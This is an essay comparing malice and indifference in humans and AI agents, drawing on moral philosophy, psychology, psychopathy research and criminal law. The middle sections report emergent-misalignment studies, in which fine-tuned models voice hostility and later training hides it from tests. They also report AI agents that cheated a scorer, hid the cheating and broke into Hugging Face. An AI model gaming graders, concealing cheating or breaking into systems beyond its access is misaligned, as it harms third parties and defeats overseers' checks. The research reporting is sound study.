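In *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky asks his readers to suppose that somebody has proved to them that nothing is right and nothing is forbidden. He asks whether they would still tip cab drivers, and whether they would cheat on their partners or leave an unconscious child on the train tracks. He also warns them against assuming that they would wear black, write gloomy poetry and call altruists fools, since they would have no reason to do that either.

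He explained the point of the question the next day, in *The Moral Void*. Most people can imagine saving the child without any moral justification, but he noticed that no reader had offered to spend their life spreading their genes as widely as possible. Some people think evolution gives us this purpose, but nobody would pursue it if they stopped thinking it was moral. The question therefore separates what people care about directly from what they do only because they think it is right. If morality were proved to be an illusion, someone who cares about the child directly would lose the moral reason to save the child but would still want to.

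Many early comments on *What Would You Do Without Morality?* said little or nothing would change. One reader had tried living without meaning for a week and found life went on much as before. Another expected to do less for abstract goods but still to respond to whatever was in front of him. A third joked about building a dangerous AI, but partly to take revenge on Yudkowsky for the proof, so even the joke included a motive for harm beyond the loss of morality.

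Yudkowsky had also asked his readers to suppose that "all utilities equaled zero", and some of them took this to mean that they would no longer want anything. One pointed out that a machine that valued every action equally would have to pick at random, and its movements would look like a seizure. Such a machine differs from the builder in the anthill story, who has no morals but wants a road. An agent that wanted nothing might damage something by accident, but it would not organise a construction project.

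These answers are only people's guesses about themselves. One commenter suspected that there would be more stealing and murder, but that nobody wanted to admit in public that they would join in. Another thought that those who expected no change mostly disbelieved in morality already. If so, their ordinary lives are some evidence that people can disbelieve in morality and still behave decently, but we can't infer from them how a committed believer would react to the proof.

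*The Moral Void* also describes a case where moral belief made people more accepting of killing. In 1966 the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin read 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army killed everyone in Jericho, and asked whether Joshua had acted rightly. Two-thirds of them approved, and 26 per cent totally disapproved. Tamarin told another 168 children the same story, but set it in ancient China and replaced Joshua with a "General Lin". Only 7 per cent of them approved, and 75 per cent completely disapproved.

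Yudkowsky concludes that the word "God" can switch off people's morality. But the Israelites were also the children's own people, whereas General Lin was a foreigner, so loyalty may explain some of the difference in approval. Approving of a massacre in a story is also very different from taking part in one. The children who approved still believed in right and wrong, since they said Joshua had acted rightly. Their moral beliefs seem to have removed a restriction on killing that the other children kept.

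### Philosophers who gave up morality

Joel Marks, an emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of New Haven, had defended Kant's ethics in a magazine column for ten years when he decided that nothing is right or wrong. He announced this to his readers in 2010 in *An Amoral Manifesto (Part I)* and admitted that it had shocked him.

Marks argues that morality consists of commands, and that commands make sense only if somebody issues them. He is an atheist, so he thinks nobody does. He compares the appearance of moral commands to the appearance of design in nature. People once thought the fit between animals and their surroundings proved there was a designer, until Darwin explained it without one. Marks thinks evolution and upbringing can likewise explain why we feel bound by moral rules.

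He still argues against eating meat. He no longer thinks factory farming is wrong, but he wants animals not to suffer or die early for purposes he considers trivial. If he met another amoralist who ate meat, he would tell her how farms treat animals and hope she felt as he did. If she already knew and did not care, he would stop arguing with her and try to win over enough other people to outvote and outspend her. He concludes that morality is largely unnecessary in daily life, and that removing it "would at worst make no difference in the world".

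In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)*, Marks answers readers who assumed that someone without morality must be selfish. He accepts that only his own desires move him. But a desire can be for anything, and he might want his neighbour's welfare so much that he would sacrifice himself for her.

Marks calls himself an amoralist, but he is not an indifferent agent. His wish that animals not suffer counts against harming them, and he acts on it, so he still has a moral restriction in the sense used here. Rousseau's forest-dwellers similarly had pity but no moral ideas. Marks has shown that a person can stop believing in moral rules without losing concern for others. But he was a committed moralist for most of his life and may have formed his desires then, so his case does not establish that people who never had the rules would develop such concern.

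Marks considers the further objection that, if societies everywhere teach morality, people's natural motives may not be enough to hold a society together. He replies that it would be odd if believing the truth were bad for us. This reply is weak because false beliefs are sometimes useful. For example, a hiker who thinks a cliff edge is five metres closer than it is will be safer than one who knows exactly where it is. Marks admits that researchers would have to test the effect of giving up morality.

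The philosopher Richard Joyce also thinks that moral claims are untrue, but he believes people would lose more by giving them up. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he imagines somebody who has resolved to do fifty sit-ups a day. Doing slightly fewer would be nearly as good for him, but if he lets himself think so, he may soon be doing none. He does better to tell himself that he simply must do fifty. Similarly, someone who thinks of stealing as forbidden may resist temptation better than someone who reflects that honesty usually pays. Joyce calls what moral judgement adds to a norm "practical clout" (mentioned in Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, *Signaling (in)tolerance*, 2025). He therefore suggests that we might keep thinking in moral terms, as a useful fiction.

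In the earlier model of choice, *k* is how much breaking a prohibition counts against an action. Suppose a person gives others a weight *w* of 1, and his *k* is 2 because he would feel guilty about breaking the rule. He refuses to do harm for any net gain up to 3. If he stops believing in the rule and no longer feels guilty, he refuses only for net gains up to 1. Marks thinks *k* has little effect in ordinary life and Joyce thinks it often matters, but on either view *w* is still 1 after he loses the belief.

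### Experiments on moral belief

Psychologists have tested a mild version of what happened to Marks. They tell people something meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in objective morality, then measure how much those people give or cheat.

In *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) report an experiment near subway stations in Boston. Durwin, working as a canvasser for a children's charity, stopped 138 passers-by. He asked some whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever you happen to be from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. The rest heard neither question.

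People who heard the question about real right and wrong were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups, which donated at almost the same rate. Durwin knew the hypothesis and might have influenced people, but he and Young found the same pattern with canvassers who did not know it.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked people online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. They softened the question against objective morality to ask whether each person must discover his or her own moral truths. They had usable answers from 191 people.

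| Question asked first | Average offer | Share who offered anything |
|---|---|---|
| Are some things just right or wrong? | $9.86 | 80% |
| Must each person find their own moral truths? | $7.32 | 90% |
| Are online studies beneficial? | $6.17 | 90% |

The question about real right and wrong raised the average offer by about half a standard deviation over the neutral question, and by about a third over the question about personal moral truths. The average rose because more people said they would give the whole $20. The share of people who offered anything did not rise. If anything, it fell, although that difference could easily be chance.

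Casting doubt on objective morality did not make people less generous than those who had heard nothing about morality. Young and Durwin did not emphasise this result, but it is the most important one for the present question. In the online experiment, those exposed to the doubts offered slightly more, though again the difference could be due to chance. If a belief in objective morality were all that kept people from being selfish, weakening it should have reduced donations.

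The questions may have been too weak to change anyone's beliefs. On the street, all but one of the people asked agreed with whichever question they heard, which suggests that they were being polite or saw no conflict between the two. Participants may also have had little belief in objective morality to weaken. Moss and colleagues review evidence that ordinary people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that recent studies have found relative answers more often. They also found that people see relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and as having better moral character, which suggests that few people expect a relativist to be dangerous.

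Experiments published by Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak in 2013 provide stronger evidence that doubt about morality affects behaviour. In one of them, as described in *Moral Relativism, Religion, Darwinism, and Unethical Behavior* (O'Boyle, 2018), people who read an argument for a controversial cultural practice were more likely to cheat at a dice game than people who read a case for absolute morality. This could mean that relativism weakens the rule against cheating. But people who have just read a defence of a practice that most people condemn may also conclude that the experimenters are unlikely to mind a little cheating.

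O'Boyle's own study, an undergraduate thesis, used a question from Rai and Holyoak about a $4 grocery item with a price tag of 4 cents. She gave 250 people a short passage about God, evolution or planets, and asked how likely they would be to pay the 4 cents. The passages made no significant difference to their answers or to their belief in moral relativism. Since their belief did not change, the study cannot show how a change in belief would have affected their answers.

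Similar experiments have often failed when other researchers repeated them. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. Nadelhoffer and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce this in five studies with a total of 2,499 people (their summary appears in MindBlog's *Reconsidering the value of believing in free will*, 2020). In another well-known experiment, people cheated less after a moral reminder. When 25 laboratories repeated it, using a task where cheating would raise people's reported scores, those who had been reminded reported very slightly higher scores than the rest. Young and Durwin's finding, which comes from two experiments with fewer than 350 people in total, therefore deserves some caution.

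Even if all these results are correct, they concern small sums of money, and nobody in the experiments had a chance to injure anyone. The clearest effect was on gifts to poor children the donors would never meet. That fits the reader of Yudkowsky's post who expected to lose interest in abstract goods but not in the people around him. Moral belief may do more for distant strangers, for whom most people feel little, than for a child on the tracks.

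### Williams's gangster

Readers of *The Moral Void* also discussed what would happen if they lost the feeling and not just the belief. One wrote that he would not kill even if some authority told him it was right, because other people's pain hurts him too. Another asked if he would take a pill that let him hurt people without remorse. He said no, but someone else in the discussion was willing to take it.

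In the first chapter of *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who might not need the pill, an amoralist, and asks what we could say to him. Williams first looks at what such a man has to give up. When others treat him as he treats them, he can dislike it and hit back, but he cannot resent it or complain, because resentment involves thinking that they have done wrong. He also depends on other people not being like him, since he can profit from breaking promises only while most people keep theirs.

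Williams then imagines him as a gangster from a film, ruthless in business but fond of his mother and his child. If his mother is ill, he helps her because she needs help. He helps only a few people, and only when he feels like it. But Williams argues that a man who can do this already understands what it is to act for somebody else's sake. To become moral, he would have to extend his sympathy to more people, not acquire a new kind of motive.

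The gangster might give his mother a weight of 1 and a shopkeeper who owes him money a weight of 0. He will have the shopkeeper's legs broken if that makes other debtors pay, but will leave him alone if the shopkeeper pays.

Williams thought a man who cared about nobody would be more like a psychopath than a gangster, and he did not believe that an argument could change such a man. But even when we cannot argue someone into kindness, whether he will attack us depends on what he wants.

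### Psychopathy and violence

Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with a checklist that the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor interviews a person, reads their records and scores the person on twenty items, including callousness, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and a varied criminal history. In North America, the usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30 out of 40.

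Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter (2002) used the psychopathy checklist in *In Cold Blood*, a study of 125 people in Canadian prisons for homicide. They called a killing *instrumental* if the killer had planned it to achieve some further goal, without a strong emotional reaction just before it, and *reactive* if it was an impulsive response to something such as an insult or a fight. They classed 93 per cent of the psychopaths' homicides as primarily instrumental, compared with 48 per cent of those committed by non-psychopaths.

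This is roughly what we would expect if psychopaths are indifferent agents. A man who gives his victim's life no weight needs only a reason to kill, whereas many people with ordinary feelings will kill only when overwhelmed by rage or panic. Most of the psychopaths seem to have killed because the death was useful to them. The noise experiment described earlier also fits, since sadism, but not psychopathy, seemed to predict who would work for the chance to hurt someone.

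But "instrumental" is a broader category than harm as a means. Someone who has hated his brother for years may plan the killing and carry it out calmly, and in a police file it would look much the same as a killing for the inheritance. Some psychopaths also enjoy cruelty. In a later study of sexual murders, Porter, Woodworth and colleagues found signs of sadism more often in those committed by psychopaths. Blais, Solodukhin and Forth (2014) combined earlier studies and found that people with high psychopathy scores committed more reactive violence as well as more instrumental violence. Their impulsiveness, which is different from a lack of concern for others, could explain the reactive violence.

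A more serious limitation of prison samples is that everyone in them has already committed a crime. Suppose that 10,000 people feel nothing for others, and that ten of them kill somebody, nine for gain and one in a rage. A researcher who interviews the killers in prison will find that 90 per cent of their homicides were instrumental. She would find the same if 5,000 had killed, 4,500 of them for gain. Woodworth and Porter's percentages therefore describe the homicides that psychopaths commit, but not how likely a person without moral feeling is to commit one.

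Prison records also leave out callous people who have never broken the law or have never been caught. A surgeon who feels nothing for her patients may treat them well for forty years because she likes the money and the difficulty of the work. In addition, the checklist gives points for criminal behaviour, so a law-abiding person with no conscience will score lower than a burglar with no conscience. Some of the link between psychopathy and crime therefore comes from the way psychologists measure psychopathy.

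### Language models that answer with hostility

Researchers can train several copies of one language model differently and ask them all the same questions. This is similar to removing a person's conscience to see what happens, which they cannot do.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow task. The task was to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. It sometimes gave violent advice, and when they asked for its philosophical thoughts, it responded that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. They published the work in *Nature* in January 2026, and Nature Asia (2026) notes that the effect also appeared in other advanced models, including one from the Chinese company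 Alibaba.

According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Misaligned answers included careless or harmful advice as well as hostile statements, so fewer than one answer in five expressed a wish to hurt or dominate people.

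Betley and colleagues also trained control models to comply with harmful requests. These models had lost much of a language model's usual tendency to refuse such requests, so they are the closest match to an agent whose moral restriction has been removed. They agreed to harmful requests far more often than the insecure-code models did, but they seldom gave misaligned answers to the same open-ended questions.

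| Version of the model | Asked to help with harm | Asked an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | mostly refuses | no misaligned answers |
| Trained to comply with harmful requests | often helps | few misaligned answers |
| Trained to write insecure code | mostly refuses | about 20% misaligned answers |

In these two models, the lack of restriction and the inclination to harm occurred separately. The model that complied with harmful requests had lost most of its restriction without becoming hostile. It was like a locksmith who will open any door for anyone who pays but does not look for houses to rob. Such a locksmith can still help burglars do a great deal of damage. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, but it gave hostile answers even when users had not asked for anything harmful.

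Betley and colleagues had two other controls. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models did not become misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. Training a model to write insecure code is therefore not enough to produce the effect. The effect seems to depend on whether the flaws look like an attempt to harm the user.

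*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses one explanation, that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. A new draughtsman given hundreds of sabotaged blueprints to copy would conclude that he was working for criminals, unless his firm told him that the blueprints were for a course on spotting faults. Similarly, a model trained on secretly flawed code may come to imitate the sort of person who would write it, and such a person would presumably have unpleasant views on other subjects too.

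The experiments in that paper partly support this. Before training the model on anything harmful, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity connected with such a character, and changing that pattern affected the misalignment. Spreading the same amount of bad training material over more subjects made the model more broadly misaligned, rather than diluting the effect. This makes sense if the model is learning about a character, because somebody who gives bad advice about code, medicine and money is probably malicious, whereas somebody who only writes bad code may just have one odd habit. Wang and colleagues, whose work *Follow the Gradient* also summarises, found that "misaligned persona" features inside models predict and control the misalignment.

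Even if the hostile character was there all along, the control models are evidence that the ordinary model is not like a man who has long wanted to hurt his neighbour and whose conscience restrains him. If it were, removing the restriction would release the hostility. Training the control models to comply with harmful requests weakened the restriction, but the hostile character mostly did not appear. It appeared when training gave the model a reason to play that character.

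Later work found that the effect is less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested GPT-4o and twelve open models from four families. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed it consistently, and it was concentrated in the largest ones. The models also learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so researchers could stop training in between and get a model that writes insecure code but does not give hostile answers to other questions.

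Another follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), found that further training can hide hostility from standard tests without removing it. The study took models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained them further on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1 per cent, but it still sometimes gave misaligned answers when the questions resembled the original coding examples.

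All these results concern what models write, and a model can write that humans should be slaves without trying to enslave them, just as an actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead. A model that is only answering questions in a chat window also has no chance to show a hostile inclination by the earlier tests, such as giving something up to do harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks did real damage outside the test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder at first reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents did this to steal solutions to the tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produces them.

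METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated this incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason they gave was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks, or access to computers and accounts.

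The attack is a clear case of harm as a means. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought they could find information they wanted there. Nothing in Greenblatt's summary suggests that any of them also wanted the company to suffer a loss. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, even though they worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer.

Someone who knew only that hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company might have suspected that the agents were hostile. OpenAI's early account corrected that impression but still misidentified the agents' main goal. Investigators had to read the agents' reasoning to identify it. Such reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may leave out or misdescribe what led it to act.

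We also can't tell from the break-in whether the agents had no moral restriction or overrode a weak one. Greenblatt says that an internal OpenAI model, which the investigators called "highly persistent", was responsible for most of the attack. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that companies would build AIs that keep trying. An agent under strong pressure to get a good score may do things that it would refuse to do if asked directly. About 500 of the agents that had been cheating together did not join the attack. They may have had scruples or no use for anything Hugging Face held.

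### Comparing the evidence

People and models in these cases had lost different things, so we cannot simply add the results together.

| Case | What is missing or weakened | What the agent still wants | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | belief in right and wrong | animals not to suffer | campaigns against eating meat |
| Psychopathic killers | most moral feeling | money, sex, status, sometimes revenge | kill mostly for a further goal |
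| Models trained to comply | refusal of harmful requests | apparently to do what users ask | help with harm, but seldom suggest it |

Marks lost his belief but kept his concern, so his case cannot show what an indifferent agent would do. Psychopaths are much closer to indifference, at least towards most people, but researchers have mainly studied those in prison. The retrained models can be properly compared with the originals because the two were identical before retraining. However, a model's willingness to help with a harmful request may have little to do with how it would treat people while pursuing its own goal. The OpenAI agents were pursuing a goal, but nobody had removed their restrictions on purpose, so there was no matching group of agents with restrictions intact.

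The cases also differ in what restrains behavior in place of morality. Marks has friends, habits and a reputation, and he points out that honesty may be good policy for somebody without morals. A psychopath in a city has to worry about the police. A language model answering questions faces no such consequences, which makes it more surprising that the control models did not become hostile.

A more direct test would give the models goals and a harmless alternative. Suppose researchers put copies of a model in a simulated company and offered each copy two ways to finish a job. One takes ten minutes and wipes out a colleague's work, and the other takes nine minutes and leaves it intact. An indifferent model would always take the nine-minute route because it is quicker. If the insecure-code model regularly chose the slower, harmful route, that would be much better evidence of a hostile inclination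 than anything it says about enslaving humanity. The researchers could then make the harmless route take eleven minutes. An indifferent model would now wipe out the colleague's work to save a minute, and only a model with some concern for the colleague would take the harmless route.

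## Whether indifference is as blameworthy as malice

Predicting what an agent will do is a different task from deciding how much to blame it. Suppose two factory owners each poison a river and kill ten people downstream, one to save the price of a filter and the other because he hates the villagers. If filters become cheap, the first owner will fit one and the second won't, so the survivors have more to fear from the second. That doesn't settle whether the first is any less guilty of the ten deaths. The amount of harm doesn't settle how much blame someone deserves either. Many people would think worse of a man who poisons his neighbour's roses out of spite than of a driver who kills a stranger through a moment's inattention, even though the driver does far more harm.

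### How criminal law grades killers

Criminal courts have to answer this question because they sentence people. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, has four levels of fault. They are easiest to compare using one example, a builder who demolishes a house where a homeless man is sleeping.

| Level | The builder's state of mind |
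|---|---|
| Purpose | He demolishes the house so that the man will die. |
| Knowledge | He only wants to clear the site, but he is practically certain that the man will die. |
| Recklessness | He knows there is a serious risk that somebody is inside, and goes ahead without good reason. |
| Negligence | It never occurs to him that somebody might be inside, though it should have. |

A builder who kills a man out of hatred and one who kills him for an inheritance both kill purposely, because the top level includes harm as a means as well as harm for its own sake. An indifferent builder who knowingly kills the man as a by-product is one level lower. But under the Code, which Open Casebook's *Homicide* reprints, purposeful and knowing killings are both murder. The hostile killer and the indifferent one therefore commit the same crime when death is practically certain.

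Reckless killing is normally manslaughter, as vLex's *Criminal Homicide* explains. It becomes murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The Model Penal Code presumes such indifference when someone kills recklessly during certain other crimes, such as robbery.

Recklessness can amount to murder. Suppose a man fires his rifle at a passing train for fun, with a one in ten chance of killing somebody. If someone dies, he hasn't killed knowingly, because he wasn't certain that anyone would. But he would have fired just as readily if the train had been full and the chance had been nine in ten, so he differs from someone who kills knowingly only in how full the train was. The Code's drafters thought that some reckless killers deserved the same grade as deliberate ones for this kind of reason. A driver who overtakes on a bend because he is late for work may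 take an equal risk. But if he would have stayed behind the lorry had the chance of killing someone been nine in ten, he gives other people's lives some weight, and manslaughter seems the better description.

Under a murder law based on extreme indifference, a jury can convict a killer without determining what he wanted. vLex's *Neitzel v. State* reports an Alaskan case in which a man who had been drinking fired a rifle at a woman named Reedy and killed her. Eyewitnesses could not tell whether he meant to punish her for drinking his vodka, frighten her, show how close he could shoot without hitting her, or just have fun. He said he remembered nothing. The trial court convicted him of murder under the state's extreme-indifference law.

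### Register and Feingold

Judges have disagreed about whether "indifference" in these laws refers to anything in the killer's mind. In New York the phrase is "depraved indifference to human life", and the leading case began in a crowded bar in Rochester in 1977. Bruce Register, who had been drinking heavily, shot two men during a quarrel. He then shot and killed a third, Marvin Lindsey, who was walking past, for no reason anyone could explain.

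The jury acquitted Register of intentional murder but convicted him of depraved indifference murder. In 1983 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the conviction by four votes to three. The same court's decision in *People v Feingold* recounts that the majority held that "depraved indifference" described the objective circumstances of the killing, such as a man firing a gun in a packed bar. Prosecutors had to prove that the killer was reckless, but not that he had any particular attitude to human life. The three dissenters thought the phrase described a state of mind.

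A failed suicide later showed what was wrong with the majority's rule. In 2003 Lawrence Feingold sealed the door of his Manhattan apartment, turned on the gas and took tranquillisers. A spark set off an explosion that wrecked neighbouring apartments but seriously hurt nobody else. Prosecutors charged him with a form of reckless endangerment that requires depraved indifference. The New York Sun's *High Court Rules State of Mind Must Be Proved* reports that the trial judge did not think Feingold lacked regard for other people's lives, and attributed the act to depression and Feingold's "focus on his troubles and himself". The judge still found him guilty, because under the Register rule only the danger mattered.

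In 2006 the New York Court of Appeals overruled Register, held that depraved indifference is a culpable mental state, and reduced Feingold's conviction to a lesser offence. His case shows the difference between failing to think about people and not caring about them. If somebody had reminded Feingold of the family upstairs, he might well have turned off the gas, whereas an indifferent man would have left it on.

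The court had already decided in 2005 that someone who sets out to hurt a particular person is hardly ever guilty of depraved indifference. LexPlug's *People v. Suarez* gives the example of Trisha McPherson, who stabbed her former boyfriend in the chest during an argument about child support. She was not indifferent to him. New York law therefore treats intent to kill and indifference as different states of mind, but it classes killing with either one as murder in the same degree.

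Prosecutors can still prove indifference under the newer rule. Lippman (2013), in *People v Heidgen*, upheld the murder convictions of three people who had killed while driving with outrageous recklessness under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

Giving two crimes the same grade is only modest evidence that they are equally blameworthy. Legislators also consider deterrence and what prosecutors can prove, and a judge can give a torturer a longer sentence than a reckless driver within the same grade. Some legislatures also distinguish malice from indifference less clearly than the New York court did. A Colorado murder statute, which Open Casebook also reprints, refers to "universal malice manifesting extreme indifference". Taken literally, this describes someone who wishes harm to everyone and doesn't care what happens to them.

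### The chairman who did not care

People outside the courts also mix the two attitudes. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits. In one version, the vice-president adds that it will harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and starts the programme because he wants only profit. The environment suffers. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

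Knobe asked people whether the chairman had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. He then gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who says he doesn't care what happens to his soldiers and orders them up a hill. The order moves them into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

| Story | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|
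| Chairman, New York | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant, New York | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, Germany | 90.5% | 7.5% |

The German figures come from Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, who put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people. Most other replications have also succeeded. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two successes from 2018. In one, Many Labs 2, the gap between the two versions was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's experiment. But in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tried several stories on an Iranian sample and did not find the pattern in any of them.

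Philosophers disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how we ordinarily apply the word "intentionally". Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional mainly to show they blame the chairman, since "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. Others think the wish to blame him distorts people's judgement. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that one explanation fits everyone, because some people don't show the effect and its strength varies with gender, migration background and whether someone is a manager.

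The story may also suggest more than indifference. The chairman is warned of the harm and dismisses the warning. A listener could reasonably take that as contempt, just as a guest in muddy boots who says "I don't care about your carpet" sounds rude even if he means it literally.

The experiment is good evidence that people readily call harm intentional when the person who caused it merely didn't care about it. It is weaker evidence that they think such a person is hostile, because Knobe did not ask whether the chairman *wanted* to harm the environment, or would have given up any profit to do so. A person might answer no to both questions and still call the harm intentional.

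On a scale from 0 to 6, people in the two New York experiments gave an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and only 1.4 for praise when it was good. The chairman gives the environment no weight in either story. If that were morally neutral, he should deserve about as little blame as praise. People seem to expect some concern from him, so having none counts against him. In terms of the medieval distinction, they treat his indifference as a privation, the lack of something that ought to be there.

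### Being guided by harm

Many philosophers nevertheless think it worse to aim at harm than to cause it knowingly while aiming at something else. This view underlies the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas held that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In later versions, causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

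In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel tried to explain why aiming at harm should matter so much. In his example, your friends are badly hurt after a car crash on a lonely road. The only car nearby belongs to an old woman, who is frightened by your desperation and has locked herself in the bathroom. You could probably make her tell you where the keys are by twisting her grandchild's arm.

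Nagel argues that a person who aims at a result lets it guide what he does. If you are twisting a child's arm to hurt him and he doesn't cry out, you have to twist harder or try the other arm. When he does cry out, the pain he offers as a reason to stop is your reason to go on. Nagel thinks evil should repel us, so anyone who aims at it is "swimming head-on against the normative current".

He also says, in mathematical terms, that what you do becomes a positive function of the evil when it ought to be a negative one. A malicious person, with a negative weight, behaves this way, whereas an indifferent person's conduct doesn't vary with the pain. The arm-twister resembles the malicious person only until the grandmother gives up the keys. A malicious person would keep twisting after that.

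Nagel himself raised the best objection, which is that someone who aims at evil only as a means is really guided by the overall good, since the child's pain is worth inflicting only because it saves your friends. He thought this was a true dilemma between looking at an action from inside and from outside, with no natural resolution. But the objection doesn't apply to a malicious person, who has no further good in view. It casts doubt on whether harm as a means is worse than harm as a by-product, but not on Nagel's case against malice.

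The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse indifference either. It usually requires the good to be large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require agents to look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that people who cause unintended harm must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. An indifferent bomber would satisfy these conditions only by luck, since he would fly over a crowded street to save a litre of fuel.

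Critics of double effect such as T. M. Scanlon deny that an agent's intentions make an otherwise permissible act wrong. They think bad intentions show a fault in how the agent reasoned. If they are right, double effect is mistaken about which bombs a pilot may drop, but his reasoning still matters to how much we blame him. Both pilots reasoned badly, the malicious one because he counted the deaths as a reason for the raid and the indifferent one because he didn't count them at all.

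### Using a victim and ignoring one

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that some harmful choices are harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. In these cases, which Quinn called *direct agency*, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement is useful to him, and this harms them, whether or not the harm itself is useful. In *indirect agency*, he harms people without using them in this way.

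In one of Quinn's examples, doctors lack the resources to treat everyone who has a dangerous disease. They might treat only the patients who are easiest to cure, so that they save as many as possible. Or they might leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to study how the disease develops. The neglected patients may be equally badly off under either policy, but the doctors make use of them only under the second.

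Quinn's distinction separates some indifferent agents from others, though the difference would probably matter little to their victims. An AI that burned people as fuel would be using them, while one that froze them by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would be ignoring them.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, defend that reaction with a story about a library where a bomb sits in a box beside some valuable books. In one version, we ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry the box away, expecting that it will kill her. In another, we carry the box to the table where she is working, leave it there and run. Mary dies and we save the books in both versions, but we use her to save them only in the first. Her presence doesn't help us in the second, so by Quinn's test it should be easier to justify. But it seems just as bad to Fischer and colleagues,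 who add that it is so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose.

In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend a narrower version of Quinn's view, that direct agency needs a stronger justification when somebody has to suffer harm for the good to come about and the agent has chosen the least harm that will achieve it. Neither of the two stories about Mary meets these conditions, because we could have sent a robot to fetch the bomb, or put it down in an empty corner. The counterexample therefore doesn't refute the narrower version, but that version compares only agents who cause no more harm than they have to. An indifferent agent would do that only when it suited him, so he can't generally claim to be less guilty just because he ignored his victims instead of using them.

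### Callousness and evil character

Philosophers who use "evil" in the narrow sense reserve it for the very worst acts and people, and some define it in terms of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) cites Hillel Steiner, who defines evil acts as wrong acts that please the person who does them, and Colin McGinn, who says an evil character enjoys other people's pain and is pained by their pleasure. A callous person who feels nothing would not be evil by either definition. Todd Calder objects that a driver who routinely runs down pedestrians because he is indifferent to their well-being certainly seems to be an evil person, even though he takes no pleasure in it.

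Other theories define evil by what is missing in the evildoer. Adam Morton thinks evildoers lack the inner barriers that ought to stop a person from even considering harming or humiliating others. Eve Garrard's version is more exact. When a child is drowning in a shallow pond, the need to save the child is so important that keeping your clothes clean is no longer any reason to stay out of the water, which Garrard calls *silencing*. In an evildoer, the reason to save the child is silenced instead, so he cares about his clothes and the child's danger doesn't move him at all.

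This is almost a definition of an indifferent agent, but critics think it is too narrow. Suppose a man feels a slight pull to save the child, though not enough to get his trousers wet. On Garrard's account he does no evil, because the child's need moved him a little. Calder and Luke Russell find this implausible. If they are right, an agent with a weight of exactly zero is not much worse than one with a weight of 0.001, who would also let the child drown. Matthew Kramer avoids the difficulty by allowing three motives for evil acts: sadism, heartlessness and recklessness. Paul Formosa replies that people also do evil out of anger or fear, and that any such list will leave something out.

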